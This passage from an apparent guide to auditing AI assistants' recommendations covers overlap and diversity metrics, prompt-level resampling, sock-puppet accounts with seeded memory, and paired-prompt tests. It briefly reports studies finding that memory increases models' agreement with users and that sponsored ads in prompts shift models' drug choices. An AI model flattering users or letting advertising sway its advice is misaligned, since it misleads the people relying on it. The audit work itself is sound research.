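A and B both have an appearance rate of 100%. If A came first in 15 runs and B in 5, their first-place shares would be 75% and 25%.

An appearance rate differs from a share of all the names given. Service A appears in every run but makes up only 20% of the names. If the assistant added five more services to each list, A's share of the names would halve, though every user would still hear of it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) draws the same distinction for the websites that AI search engines cite.

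Mathur's *As AI becomes a gatekeeper, can India Inc influence what it recommends?*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard in July 2026, analyzes both shares in 375 answers about five consumer categories, 75 per category. For each category, the newspaper wrote five prompts and ran each one five times on each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, using a fresh conversation every time.

| Category | Brand | Answers naming it, of 75 | Answers naming it first, of 75 |
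|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospitals | Apollo | 68 | 57 |
| Health insurance | HDFC ERGO | 74 | 72 |
| Private banks | HDFC Bank | 75 | 49 |
| Private banks | ICICI Bank | 75 | 22 |
| Home appliances | LG | 74 | 71 |

The banks are a good reason to report both shares, since they would look equal on appearance rates alone. In skincare, the fifth category, Minimalist appeared in 92% of answers and Cetaphil in 84%, and the two came first about equally often.

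Mathur concludes that assistants tend to reinforce category leaders. The shares are consistent with this, but establishing it would require a baseline such as market share. HDFC Bank, for example, is India's largest private bank, so a high share may be reasonable. The newspaper had no reference menu, so it could find concentration but not omissions. It also counted only the names in each answer's main list and left out suggestions for particular specialities, where a small hospital chain would have had its best chance of appearing.

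When the auditor does have an expected share for every option, one number can summarise the mismatch:

mismatch = ½ × Σ |observed share of names − expected share of names|

The mismatch is the fraction of the names that would have to change to match the baseline. If each of the ten counselling services should get 10% of the names, the mismatch is 0.46. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), an earlier study in the same series on recommending researchers, reports one minus this number and calls it parity. The auditor should pool the runs before calculating the mismatch, because a single list of five will score at least 0.50 against a baseline spread evenly over ten options, however fair the assistant is.

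### Overlap between two lists

Jaccard similarity measures whether a second user would get the same names. The lists A, B, C, D, X and A, B, C, D, E share four of six distinct options, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The 20 runs form 190 pairs with an average similarity of 0.69, so the noise floor is 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. The score doesn't use the reference menu, so two identical lists score 1 even if every name on them is wrong. Differences in length also lower the score. If one assistant gives five names and another gives the same five plus five more, their similarity is only 0.5, even though they agree on the first five.

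An auditor comparing repeated answers needs a rule for scoring empty lists. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, compared repeated answers from four AI search services in Switzerland. They excluded a pair if both answers were empty and scored it zero if only one was. This is sensible, but the average then combines how often the assistant gives a list with how similar the lists are. Suppose an assistant gives a list in half of its runs, and the list is always the same. A quarter of the pairs score 1, half score 0, and the auditor excludes the rest, so the average is 0.33. The auditor should report frequency and similarity separately.

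Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, for d = 1 to k

A_d is the share of the first *d* names that the two lists have in common, and *k* is the length of the shorter list. The auditor chooses *p*, between 0 and 1, with higher values giving more weight to the lower places. With *p* = 0.9, two identical lists of five score only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, because the original formula is for infinite lists and this version stops at the fifth name.

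That ceiling complicates a finding in *Don't Measure Once*. For consumer electronics, brand lists from consecutive days had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 and an RBO of 0.29, and Schulte and colleagues take the low RBO as a sign that the brands' order shifts considerably. But if the lists held about five brands each, 0.29 would be 71% of the highest possible score, which is weak evidence of reordering.

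Dividing by the ceiling makes the score easier to read when the lists are equally long. For two lists of five that are identical except for one swap, the adjusted score is 0.76 if the top two names are swapped and 0.96 if the last two are. Jaccard similarity is 1 in both cases.

RBO is appropriate only if the order of the options reflects a ranking. An assistant may group its suggestions under headings such as "lowest cost" and "shortest wait" without ranking them against each other. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties arbitrarily can change the score substantially, and give versions of the formula that handle ties explicitly. Jaccard similarity is the safer choice for lists with no clear ranking.

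### Effective number of options

The assistant in the example named seven different services, but F appeared only four times. The effective number of options allows for such differences. It is the exponential of a quantity called Shannon entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is option *i*'s share of all the names. The shares are 0.20, 0.20, 0.18, 0.14, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04, which give an entropy of 1.86 and an effective number of about 6.4. The names are as spread out as they would be across 6.4 equally frequent services, compared with a maximum of 7 if the assistant had named all seven equally often.

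Some audits report entropy as a fraction of its maximum instead, and the result depends on which options the auditor counts as possible. Dividing by the maximum for the seven services that appeared gives 0.96, which looks almost perfectly even. Dividing by the maximum for all eleven, including the four that never appeared, gives 0.78.

*A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) gives a second version, 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ², which puts more weight on frequent options. In the example it is 6.1, so the choice of version hardly matters. The choice matters much more if one brand takes half of all the names and 50 others take 1% each, because the first version then gives 14 and the second gives 3.9. The first version is better for checking whether small brands appear at all, and the second is better for measuring what most users see.

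The effective number also tends to grow with the number of runs, especially for an assistant with many rare options. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, dealt with this when they measured the variety of factual claims in answers from 27 models. For each sample they estimated how complete it was:

completeness ≈ 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula *n* is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that occur once, and f₂ is the number that occur twice. The samples are then cut to equal completeness and compared. Web pages from a Google search had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The extra variety may not be useful, because the measure does not check whether a claim is true.

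No service in the counselling example appears exactly once, so f₁ is zero and the estimated completeness is 100%. This estimate covers only what the assistant tends to say in reply to this prompt. It suggests that more runs would add few new names, but it can be 100% even if the assistant never mentions G, H, I or J.

### Variety is not coverage

Suppose a second assistant answers the same question with A, B, E, G and I every time.

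| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage per run | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Coverage across runs | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Subtopic recall per run | 0.425 | 1.00 |
| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of options | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The first assistant has the higher effective number and names more of the menu over 20 runs. But it suggests nothing useful to a user who cannot pay for counselling, while the second assistant suggests a public clinic and a charity. An auditor who reported only variety would wrongly prefer the first assistant.

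Espín-Noboa and Méndez found something similar in a real audit of 22 models that recommended physicists. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made the names vary more between runs but hardly changed the mix of people by perceived gender, ethnicity or prominence. They conclude that the variation did not broaden coverage. Their finding supports this for types of physicist, but a wider set of names could still have raised coverage of individuals across runs.

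Near-duplicates can also inflate measured variety. If the assistant called clinic A by its full name in ten runs and by its initials in the other ten, and the auditor didn't merge the two names, the effective number would rise from 6.4 to 7.4. The average Jaccard similarity would fall, and the assistant would seem more varied and less stable. Repeats within one list are easier to catch. Espín-Noboa and Méndez measure them as one minus the ratio of distinct names to list length.

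Some near-duplicates have separate entries in a register, such as two clinics with the same owner, staff and prices. The auditor can keep both entries on the menu but put them in the same kind, so that the second adds nothing to subtopic recall.

### The same answers against a second menu

Another auditor might take the menu from a commercial directory that covers the wider region and charges for listings. This menu includes A to F, X and another private clinic, K, but none of the public clinics or charities. The answers are the same 20 lists.

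| Measure | Health register (A to J) | Commercial directory (A to F, X, K) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage per run | 0.43 | 0.625 |
| Highest possible with five names | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Coverage across runs | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Off-menu share | 14% | 0% |
| Subtopic recall across runs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of options | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Every name the assistant gave is now on the menu, so coverage per run reaches its maximum. X now counts as a valid answer instead of an error, and K is the only remaining omission. The four services the assistant never named no longer count against it, because the directory leaves them out too.

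The appearance rates, the Jaccard similarity and the effective number are the same under both menus because they depend only on the answers. The two columns differ only because of the choice of whether to include free services and clinics outside the city on the menu. More testing of the assistant would not settle that choice, but the user's question may. Someone who asked for counselling "in the city" has ruled out X, and for someone who mentioned being short of money, G to J are the most important entries.

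### Weighting options by importance

Plain coverage treats every missing option as equally serious. To reflect a user's needs, the auditor can give each option or kind a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of what the assistant named ÷ total weight on the menu

*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) scores search results this way, crediting each aspect of a question once, with a weight for its importance. The choice of weights can reverse the verdict on the counselling assistant:

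| | Private | Online | Public | Charity | Weighted coverage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for a user with little money | 10% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Weights for a user with good insurance | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.84 |

The assistant names a private clinic in every run and an online service in 70% of runs, so the first user's score is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.17.

The auditor can set the weights by demand. *CoverageBench* (2026) describes earlier search evaluations that weighted each subtopic by the estimated probability that it was the one a user wanted. This suits an audit of how well the assistant serves the average user. However, it gives little weight to an option that only 5% of people need, even if those people have no alternative. The auditor should report such an option's appearance rate separately. G, the nearest public clinic for some users, appeared in none of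 the 20 runs, so its true rate for this prompt is below about 14% with 95% confidence.

Weighting each option equally is also a choice, and it favours whichever kind has the most entries, such as private clinics, which make up four of the ten services on the register. An auditor who uses weights should also publish the unweighted score.

### Uncertainty and resampling by prompt

The coverage of 0.43 comes from 20 runs of one wording, so it says little about other ways of asking the question.

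Suppose the auditor writes four more wordings and runs each 20 times. Average coverage per run is 0.43, 0.38, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.33, with an overall average of 0.36. If the auditor treats the 100 runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.38. That is far too narrow, because runs of one prompt resemble each other and most of the variation is between prompts. When every prompt has the same number of runs, a better standard error is

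standard error = standard deviation of the prompt averages ÷ √(number of prompts)

This gives a standard error of 0.032. With only five prompts, the auditor should multiply it by 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96, which makes the interval 0.27 to 0.45.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for grouped questions. At the extremes, a group counts as a single observation if its answers agree perfectly, and grouping makes no difference if they are unrelated.

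For scores with no simple formula, such as the effective number, the auditor can resample whole prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random from the audit, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Take all the runs of each prompt drawn. If a prompt comes up twice, count its runs twice.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

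The free Python library *evalci* (2026) can do this. Jack and colleagues used the method in part of their audit, and their intervals were clearly wider than intervals calculated as if every combination of run and brand were independent. The increase is not always large. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared models' research ideas, resampling 200 groups of six comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

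Resampling needs a reasonable number of prompts. With the five wordings above, only 126 different sets are possible. The middle 95% of results runs from about 0.30 to 0.41, which is narrower than it should be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals for grouped questions also fail when there is little data.

The Business Standard analysis had five prompts per category, with 15 answers to each. HDFC Bank came first in 49 of 75 answers, or 65%, and an interval that ignores the grouping by prompt would be about 55% to 76%. But the bank might have come first in every answer to three of the prompts and in only four answers to the other two. The result would then depend heavily on which five prompts the newspaper wrote, and an interval based on prompts would cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The category totals don't show whether this happened. LG's result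 depends much less on the choice of prompts. It missed first place only four times, so even if all four misses came from one prompt, it was first in 11 of that prompt's 15 answers.

Advice on the number of runs is often about a single prompt. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day, because in their data that many runs brought the standard error of a brand's appearance rate below 0.10. The average standard error can be that low if many brands appear almost always or almost never, but for a brand that appears half the time, seven independent runs give a standard error of 0.19.

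To compare two options, the auditor should calculate the gap between them in each resample instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap is clearly above zero. In an example from Sielinski, one website received 9.5% of the citations across 200 queries about running gear (interval 5.5% to 12.5%), and another received 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). He treats the overlap as proof that the gap could be noise. His conclusion is probably right, since a rough calculation that treats the two shares as independent puts the gap between −0.5 and 7.5 points.

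Resampling does not work for coverage across runs because a resample cannot contain a service that was missing from the original answers. In the counselling example, the resampled score can fall below 0.60 but never rise above it. The auditor should report the original score with the number of prompts and runs used, and give an upper bound on the appearance rate of each option that never appeared.

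## Using sock-puppet accounts to test the effect of a user's history

Many audits question an assistant through the API or in a chat with memory switched off, so the assistant has no user history to draw on. Real users often have months of past conversations, which ChatGPT, Gemini and several other assistants can use when they answer. To test whether a user's history changes the options an assistant presents, an auditor can create sock-puppet accounts, give them planned histories and compare the answers they receive.

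Researchers developed the method on recommender systems, especially YouTube's. It has four steps:

1. Create accounts that look alike to the platform.
2. Give each account a history, for example by having a program watch a set list of videos.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including location, device and time.
4. Record what the platform offers each account, and compare.

### Two YouTube audits

For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained 100,000 sock puppets, which were automated browsers with their own cookies, not logged-in accounts. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos from one of five groups, ranging from left to right. The researchers scored a video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) by checking which well-known partisans the people who shared it followed on Twitter. They then recorded each puppet's homepage and followed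 the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps from a starting video.

The median slant on the homepage was −0.25 for puppets trained on the left, −0.04 for the centre and +0.29 for the right. The starting videos came evenly from the five groups, so 20% were right-wing. By the twentieth step, about 27% of videos were right-wing for puppets trained on the right.

With this many puppets, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. The slant distributions for right-trained and centre-trained puppets differed by up to 21 percentage points on the homepage, but by at most 6 points when the trail began with a centrist video.

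The audit shows that a viewer's history changes the recommendations. It cannot show whether the recommendations take viewers further than they would go by themselves, because someone who likes right-wing videos would watch some of them anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the viewer's own preferences. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One of them, the control, then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

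effect of the person's own choices = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos

All four bots had given YouTube the same history, so the gap comes from how the next videos were chosen. The researchers repeated this test for 125 people, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the bots that left the choice to YouTube watched less partisan videos than the corresponding person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers.

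This is consistent with the 2022 audit, because a right-wing history can bring more right-wing recommendations than a centrist history does, but still fewer than a viewer with that history would choose. The control is flawed, however, because the real viewers presumably found some of their later videos through YouTube's recommendations, so their viewing records do not reflect their preferences alone.

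In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. An auditor can test an assistant in the same way by giving all accounts the same conversations except for the last few.

### How audit choices alter the findings

Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2023), in *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested whether differences in method partly explain why studies of YouTube have reached conflicting conclusions. They changed one setting at a time, kept both versions running within a few seconds of each other, and compared the difference between the two versions with the difference between identical runs.

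| Audit choice | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Training on mainstream or fringe videos | Changed their popularity |
| Mainstream or fringe starting video | Changed their popularity more |
| Logged-in account or cookies only | No significant difference |
| Keeping or clearing the watch history | Changed their popularity and topics |
| Watching 10%, 25%, 50% or all of each training video | No significant difference |
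| Recording the first or the tenth step | Changed their popularity, variety and topics |

Swapping all 32 training videos changed the recommended videos' average views by 0.8 to 1.8 million more than the variation between identical runs, while swapping the one starting video changed them by 1.5 to 2.9 million. If assistants have a similar recency bias, the last conversation before the test question could outweigh all the earlier ones. An auditor studying lasting memory can guard against this by ending every account's history with the same neutral conversation.

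Most of these tests used only four crawls per setting, so "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real difference. For logged-in accounts and cookies, the 95% interval included effects of almost a million views, while the recommended videos averaged 8 or 9 million.

### Accounts run by language models

The YouTube puppets followed fixed scripts. In newer audits, a language model decides what each account does, which allows more varied behaviour.

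For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most had an assigned topic and a stance on it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to assess from each video's description and transcript whether it suited the account. If it did, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. After a day of seeding with 25 such videos and a day's wait, most accounts used TikTok for up to an hour a day for 15 days.

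The same seeding had different results for different topics. Eight accounts seeded with US politics received 5,117 videos on that topic in total, while groups of eight seeded with other topics received 735 on flat earth, 126 on vaccination and 6 on climate change. The accounts also liked any cooking video they were shown, and cooking came to dominate the feeds for every topic except politics. Pecher and colleagues interpret this as TikTok steering users away from topics prone to misinformation. They found that vaccination hashtags were about as popular as political ones, which is evidence against the explanation that there were simply too few videos to recommend. But hashtag counts are a rough baseline, and nobody outside TikTok knows how many suitable videos it could have recommended.

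In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each persona, 20 accounts served as the baseline, and three other groups of 20 differed from it in displayed age, apparent gender or location. GPT-4o had the same instructions for all four groups, so the comparison separates the effect of a user's apparent identity from the effect of their behaviour.

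Age, gender and location made little difference when averaged over the personas. Within single personas, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. This suggests that some effects are real but cancel out in the average, though about half of the significant ones could be false positives. An auditor of an assistant should likewise report results for each type of user, and treat each result with caution until a second batch of accounts confirms it.

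Two accounts with the same persona and instructions can still build up different histories, because each sees different posts and responds to them. The same happens if a language model plays the user and chats freely with an assistant. Scripted messages keep the user's side identical, although some of them will fit the assistant's replies badly.

### What existing studies show about assistants with memory

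As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have given assistant accounts different histories and compared their option sets, though several studies cover parts of the problem.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) is the study closest to this test. The researchers asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts. Nine of the questions requested five recommendations, such as films, credit cards or companies the user might like. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. On the company question, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the users' answers, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37% respectively.

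History may explain part of that drop, but the study cannot show how much. Users also got their answers through the chat window, which can itself change the options, and they were in many different places. No two participants had the same history, so the study could not measure how much answers would vary among users with identical histories. In a check of 32 usable chat links, four participants had asked the question in an existing conversation, against instructions.

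Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API. Adding a random stranger's past conversation to the prompt produced less variety than the real accounts did, while adding an invented personal profile tended to produce more. An auditor who simulates memory in these ways can therefore underestimate or overestimate the real variation.

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (*Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025) revealed a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to ten AI browser extensions. In their search tests, four of the ten built profiles from all five attributes and used them to personalise answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) used two weeks of real interaction context from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in models' agreement with the user. Both results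 make it plausible that a user's history changes the list of options an assistant presents, though neither establishes how.

The most useful study for planning an audit is *FORGETMENOT*, a privacy study by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026). They invented two people with 83 personal details each. In June and July 2026, they seeded accounts on five assistants by working these details into ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and checked which details each assistant could still produce. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and checked again.

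| Assistant | Details stored | Details in the memory list users can see | Questions about a detail answered correctly | The same, after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

Jarin and colleagues counted a detail as stored if it appeared in the visible list or in any answer to a direct question, so the first column is higher than the third. Some correct answers may be guesses, since a detail such as alcohol use has few possible values. An account that never received the details would show how often an assistant guesses correctly.

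The deletion figures come from only two invented people per assistant, so one failed deletion can change them a lot. When the conversations included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's rate after deletion was 2% instead of 24%. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that a deleted history is gone. If an auditor seeds an account as a vegetarian, wipes it and reuses it as a meat-eater, the assistant may still suggest some restaurants based on the vegetarian history.

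### Running the test on an assistant

The auditor has to use the consumer product for this test, because, as Jarin and colleagues note, the companies' APIs lack its long-term memory. The procedure is otherwise close to the one for YouTube:

1. **Write the histories.** Make them equal in length and number of conversations, and different only in the trait under test. Leave out every option on the reference menu, or the assistant may just repeat a name the user mentioned.
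2. **Assign accounts to histories at random.** Give several accounts the same history, and leave another group with none. *Know It, Act on It (2026)* uses this kind of zero-memory baseline to judge whether an answer reflects a stored preference.
3. **Seed all the accounts over the same days**, then wait. Jarin and colleagues allowed 48 hours for deletions to take effect, and *Dead Men Tell No Tales (2025)*, a small study of ChatGPT and Replika, waited a day between seeding accounts and questioning them.
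4. **Check what one or two spare accounts have stored.** Look at the memory list, ask what the assistant remembers, then ask about each detail.
5. **Ask the remaining accounts the same question**, in a new conversation, at about the same time and from the same location.
6. **Check what those accounts stored**, and record it beside their lists.
7. **Retire the accounts.** If the budget forces reuse, test wiped accounts against new ones first.

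Step 4 needs spare accounts because asking about a detail may cause the assistant to store it or give it more weight. The test question can also enter memory. *Remembering Is Not Enough (2026)*, a study of mental-health support, avoided this by freezing a research system's memory halfway through 15 sessions. An auditor of a consumer assistant usually can't do that, so each account should be used for one test question, or for several in random order.

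Step 6 helps explain a result of no difference, since the assistant may have stored the trait but not used it, or may never have stored it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait (2026)* examined 1,058 real ChatGPT conversations in which memory updates had occurred, and only 2,050 of the 22,971 turns triggered an update. The system started most of the updates itself, so the auditor has limited control over what it stores. The main comparison should still include every account in its assigned group, because dropping accounts that failed to store the trait would undo the random assignment.

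### Twin accounts

The most important control is a set of *twin accounts*, which have the same history and differ only by chance. The differences between them are the noise floor for this test.

Suppose an auditor seeds ten accounts with conversations about a tight household budget and ten with conversations about expensive holidays. Each account then asks for five hotels in Lisbon. The auditor calculates the Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap from the previous section, for every pair of lists. In 90 of these pairs, the two accounts have the same history, and in the other 100 they have different histories.

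average similarity between twins = 0.55

average similarity between different histories = 0.40

effect of history = 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15

Lists for the two kinds of user were 60% different, but lists for twins were also 45% different. Without the twins, the auditor might have attributed the whole 60% to the users' histories. Twins share about 3.5 hotels out of five, and accounts with different histories share about 2.9, so history changes roughly one name in every two lists.

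To check whether 0.15 could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels:

1. Put the 20 lists in a pile and deal them at random into two groups of ten, ignoring the real histories.
2. Calculate the gap between the within-group and between-group similarities.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, and count how often the gap is at least 0.15.

If 62 of the 10,000 shuffles produce a gap of at least 0.15, the p-value is (62 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1), or about 0.006. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. If each account answered the question several times, all its answers must stay together in the shuffle, because they come from one history.

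The test needs enough accounts to make a small p-value possible. With three accounts per history, there are only ten ways to split the six accounts into two equal groups, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With four per history, there are 35 ways, and the minimum is about 0.03.

The auditor should also report the similarity between twins separately for each history. An average of 0.55 could come from 0.70 among the budget accounts and 0.40 among the holiday accounts. The holiday accounts' lists would then be no more similar to each other than to the budget accounts' lists. Only the budget history would have narrowed the choice to a few hotels.

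Twins also differ for reasons other than random wording. The assistant may store different details from the same conversations, or the company may be testing two versions of the product on different users. Asking the same question twice from each of a few additional accounts gives a rough estimate of how much these account differences matter. If two lists from the same account have an average similarity of 0.65, then about 0.10 of the difference between twins comes from the accounts themselves.

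A gap of 0.15 is not evidence of unfairness, because someone who has talked about money worries may be glad to see cheaper hotels. The baseline determines whether the change is a fault.

### Where the test goes wrong

Invented histories are often more uniform than real ones. The 2022 YouTube puppets watched 100 political videos in a row from one part of the spectrum, which few people do. A user who mentions a tight budget in every conversation is just as unusual, so audits that use such histories may measure a larger effect than most people would experience. Auditors can mix in everyday requests, or ask volunteers for real histories, as Jain and colleagues did. New accounts are another problem because, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge, a platform may treat them differently from old ones.

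Platforms also try to detect automated accounts. Jarin and colleagues dropped Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable use, and they logged in to the other assistants by hand to get past the security checks. X temporarily locked some of Morosini and colleagues' accounts, while TikTok banned none of the accounts Pecher and colleagues used. A platform could also serve different content to accounts it suspects, which would be much harder to notice than a ban. The auditor should report how many accounts each group lost, because comparing the remaining accounts can mislead if one history triggers more bans than another.

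Location can leak through the internet address, the browser's time zone and language, or the phone number used to register. An account with a history set in Ohio and an internet address in Berlin gives the assistant conflicting information about where the user is. The problem is worse if location differs between the groups being compared. If the budget accounts all connect through one server and the holiday accounts through another, the auditor cannot tell the effect of history from the effect of location. Each server should carry equal numbers of accounts from every group. Before the test, the auditor can use a few spare accounts to ask the assistant where the user seems to be.

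### The legal position

Running false or automated accounts often breaks a platform's terms of service. The company can close the accounts and may be able to sue for breach of contract.

In the United States, researchers also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law, and dismissed the case as moot. Morosini and colleagues cite the decision as allowing researchers to violate terms of service, but it was narrower than that. It does not bind other courts or prevent a company from suing. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether written terms alone can make access unauthorised.

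In the European Union, Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their sites. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the Union. Pecher and colleagues interpret this article as permitting them to break TikTok's terms, but it does not mention false accounts. Their accounts also connected from the United States, while the article concerns risks in Europe. The European Commission has given some support to researchers who collect public data themselves. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from doing so.

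An assistant's answer to a logged-in user may not count as publicly accessible, since only that user sees it. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so for ChatGPT they should begin around the end of December. They do not cover assistants that the Commission has not designated.

Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator, and detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. To audit memory, they could request records of which stored details the assistant used in its answers. Until someone has tried this route on an assistant, auditors who run sock-puppet accounts need legal advice before they start. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic, and Pecher and colleagues held four workshops with legal and ethics experts that identified 36 risks.

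## Using paired prompts to test the effect of one detail

Paired prompts are identical except for one detail, such as the user's name, job or budget, or an advertisement above the question. An auditor can use them to test the effect of information in the message itself, and can use seeded accounts to test what an assistant does with information it has stored about a user.

The design comes from résumé experiments on hiring discrimination. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) cites the best-known result, from 2004, in which résumés with the names "Emily" and "Greg" received 50% more callbacks than those with "Lakisha" and "Jamal". An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, which limits how closely researchers can match a pair. An assistant with memory off starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so an auditor can send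 it two prompts that differ in only one detail, and repeat the test hundreds of times.

A paired test needs no reference menu, but it only compares answers with each other, so it cannot detect an option that the assistant withholds from everyone. In the counselling example, the assistant might list the same private clinics for users who wrote "I'm a man" and users who wrote "I'm a woman", and not mention the free services to either group.

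### Choosing from a list and generating one

In some paired tests the assistant chooses from a list the auditor supplies, and in others it comes up with the options itself. With a supplied list, the auditor can randomise the content and order of the options and detect quite small effects, but can't tell whether the assistant would have named any of those options unprompted. An assistant might treat a doctor fairly when her profile is one of five on the list, yet never mention her to a patient who asks for a doctor in her city. An open question is closer to what most users ask, but the answers vary more between runs.

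*Curbside Chatbots* used both methods. Its 41 models named mental-health interventions in 35,055 open answers and also rated a supplied set. They tended to give higher ratings to the interventions they named most often. The two methods can therefore agree on which options a model favours, although a detail such as a name could still affect one method's results more than the other's.

Changing the answers a model can choose from can also change its choice. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested models on opioid prescribing cases, then added "Medium (2 weeks)" and "None of the above" to the possible answers. The cases and the correct dosage stayed the same, but accuracy on dosage fell by an average of 21 percentage points among models without access to guidelines. For GPT-4.1 mini, the drop was about 33 points and similar across demographic groups, so an auditor who only compared patients with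 each other would have missed it.

### An advertisement before the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues used paired prompts to test whether advertising changes the drugs that models recommend. Their study, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared online in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. According to AboutPharma's *IA e farmaci, come la pubblicità nel prompt orienta le raccomandazioni cliniche*, the researchers ran four experiments in February 2026, with 33 clinical scenarios and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one version of each prompt, a short factual product summary, clearly labelled as sponsored, came just before the case but never asked the model to choose the product. The other version had no advertisement. The experiments produced 258,559 answers.

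In the main experiment, the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). Across 13 scenarios in which every option was clinically acceptable, they chose the advertised drug in 35.0% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from 0% to 100%. One of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

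The average conceals large differences between models. AboutPharma reports these changes:

| Model | Change in the share of answers choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +35.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +32.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.6 |

Advertising had little effect when the promoted product was a poor choice. Models endorsed a supplement with no evidence behind it in 1.6% of answers when it was advertised and 2.2% when it was not. When the advertised drug was unsuitable for the patient, 95.6% of answers followed the guidelines, compared with 94.1% without the advertisement. Advertising seems to have mainly influenced which drug models chose from among acceptable ones. An auditor who checked only whether each answer was medically sound would therefore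 have missed most of the effect.

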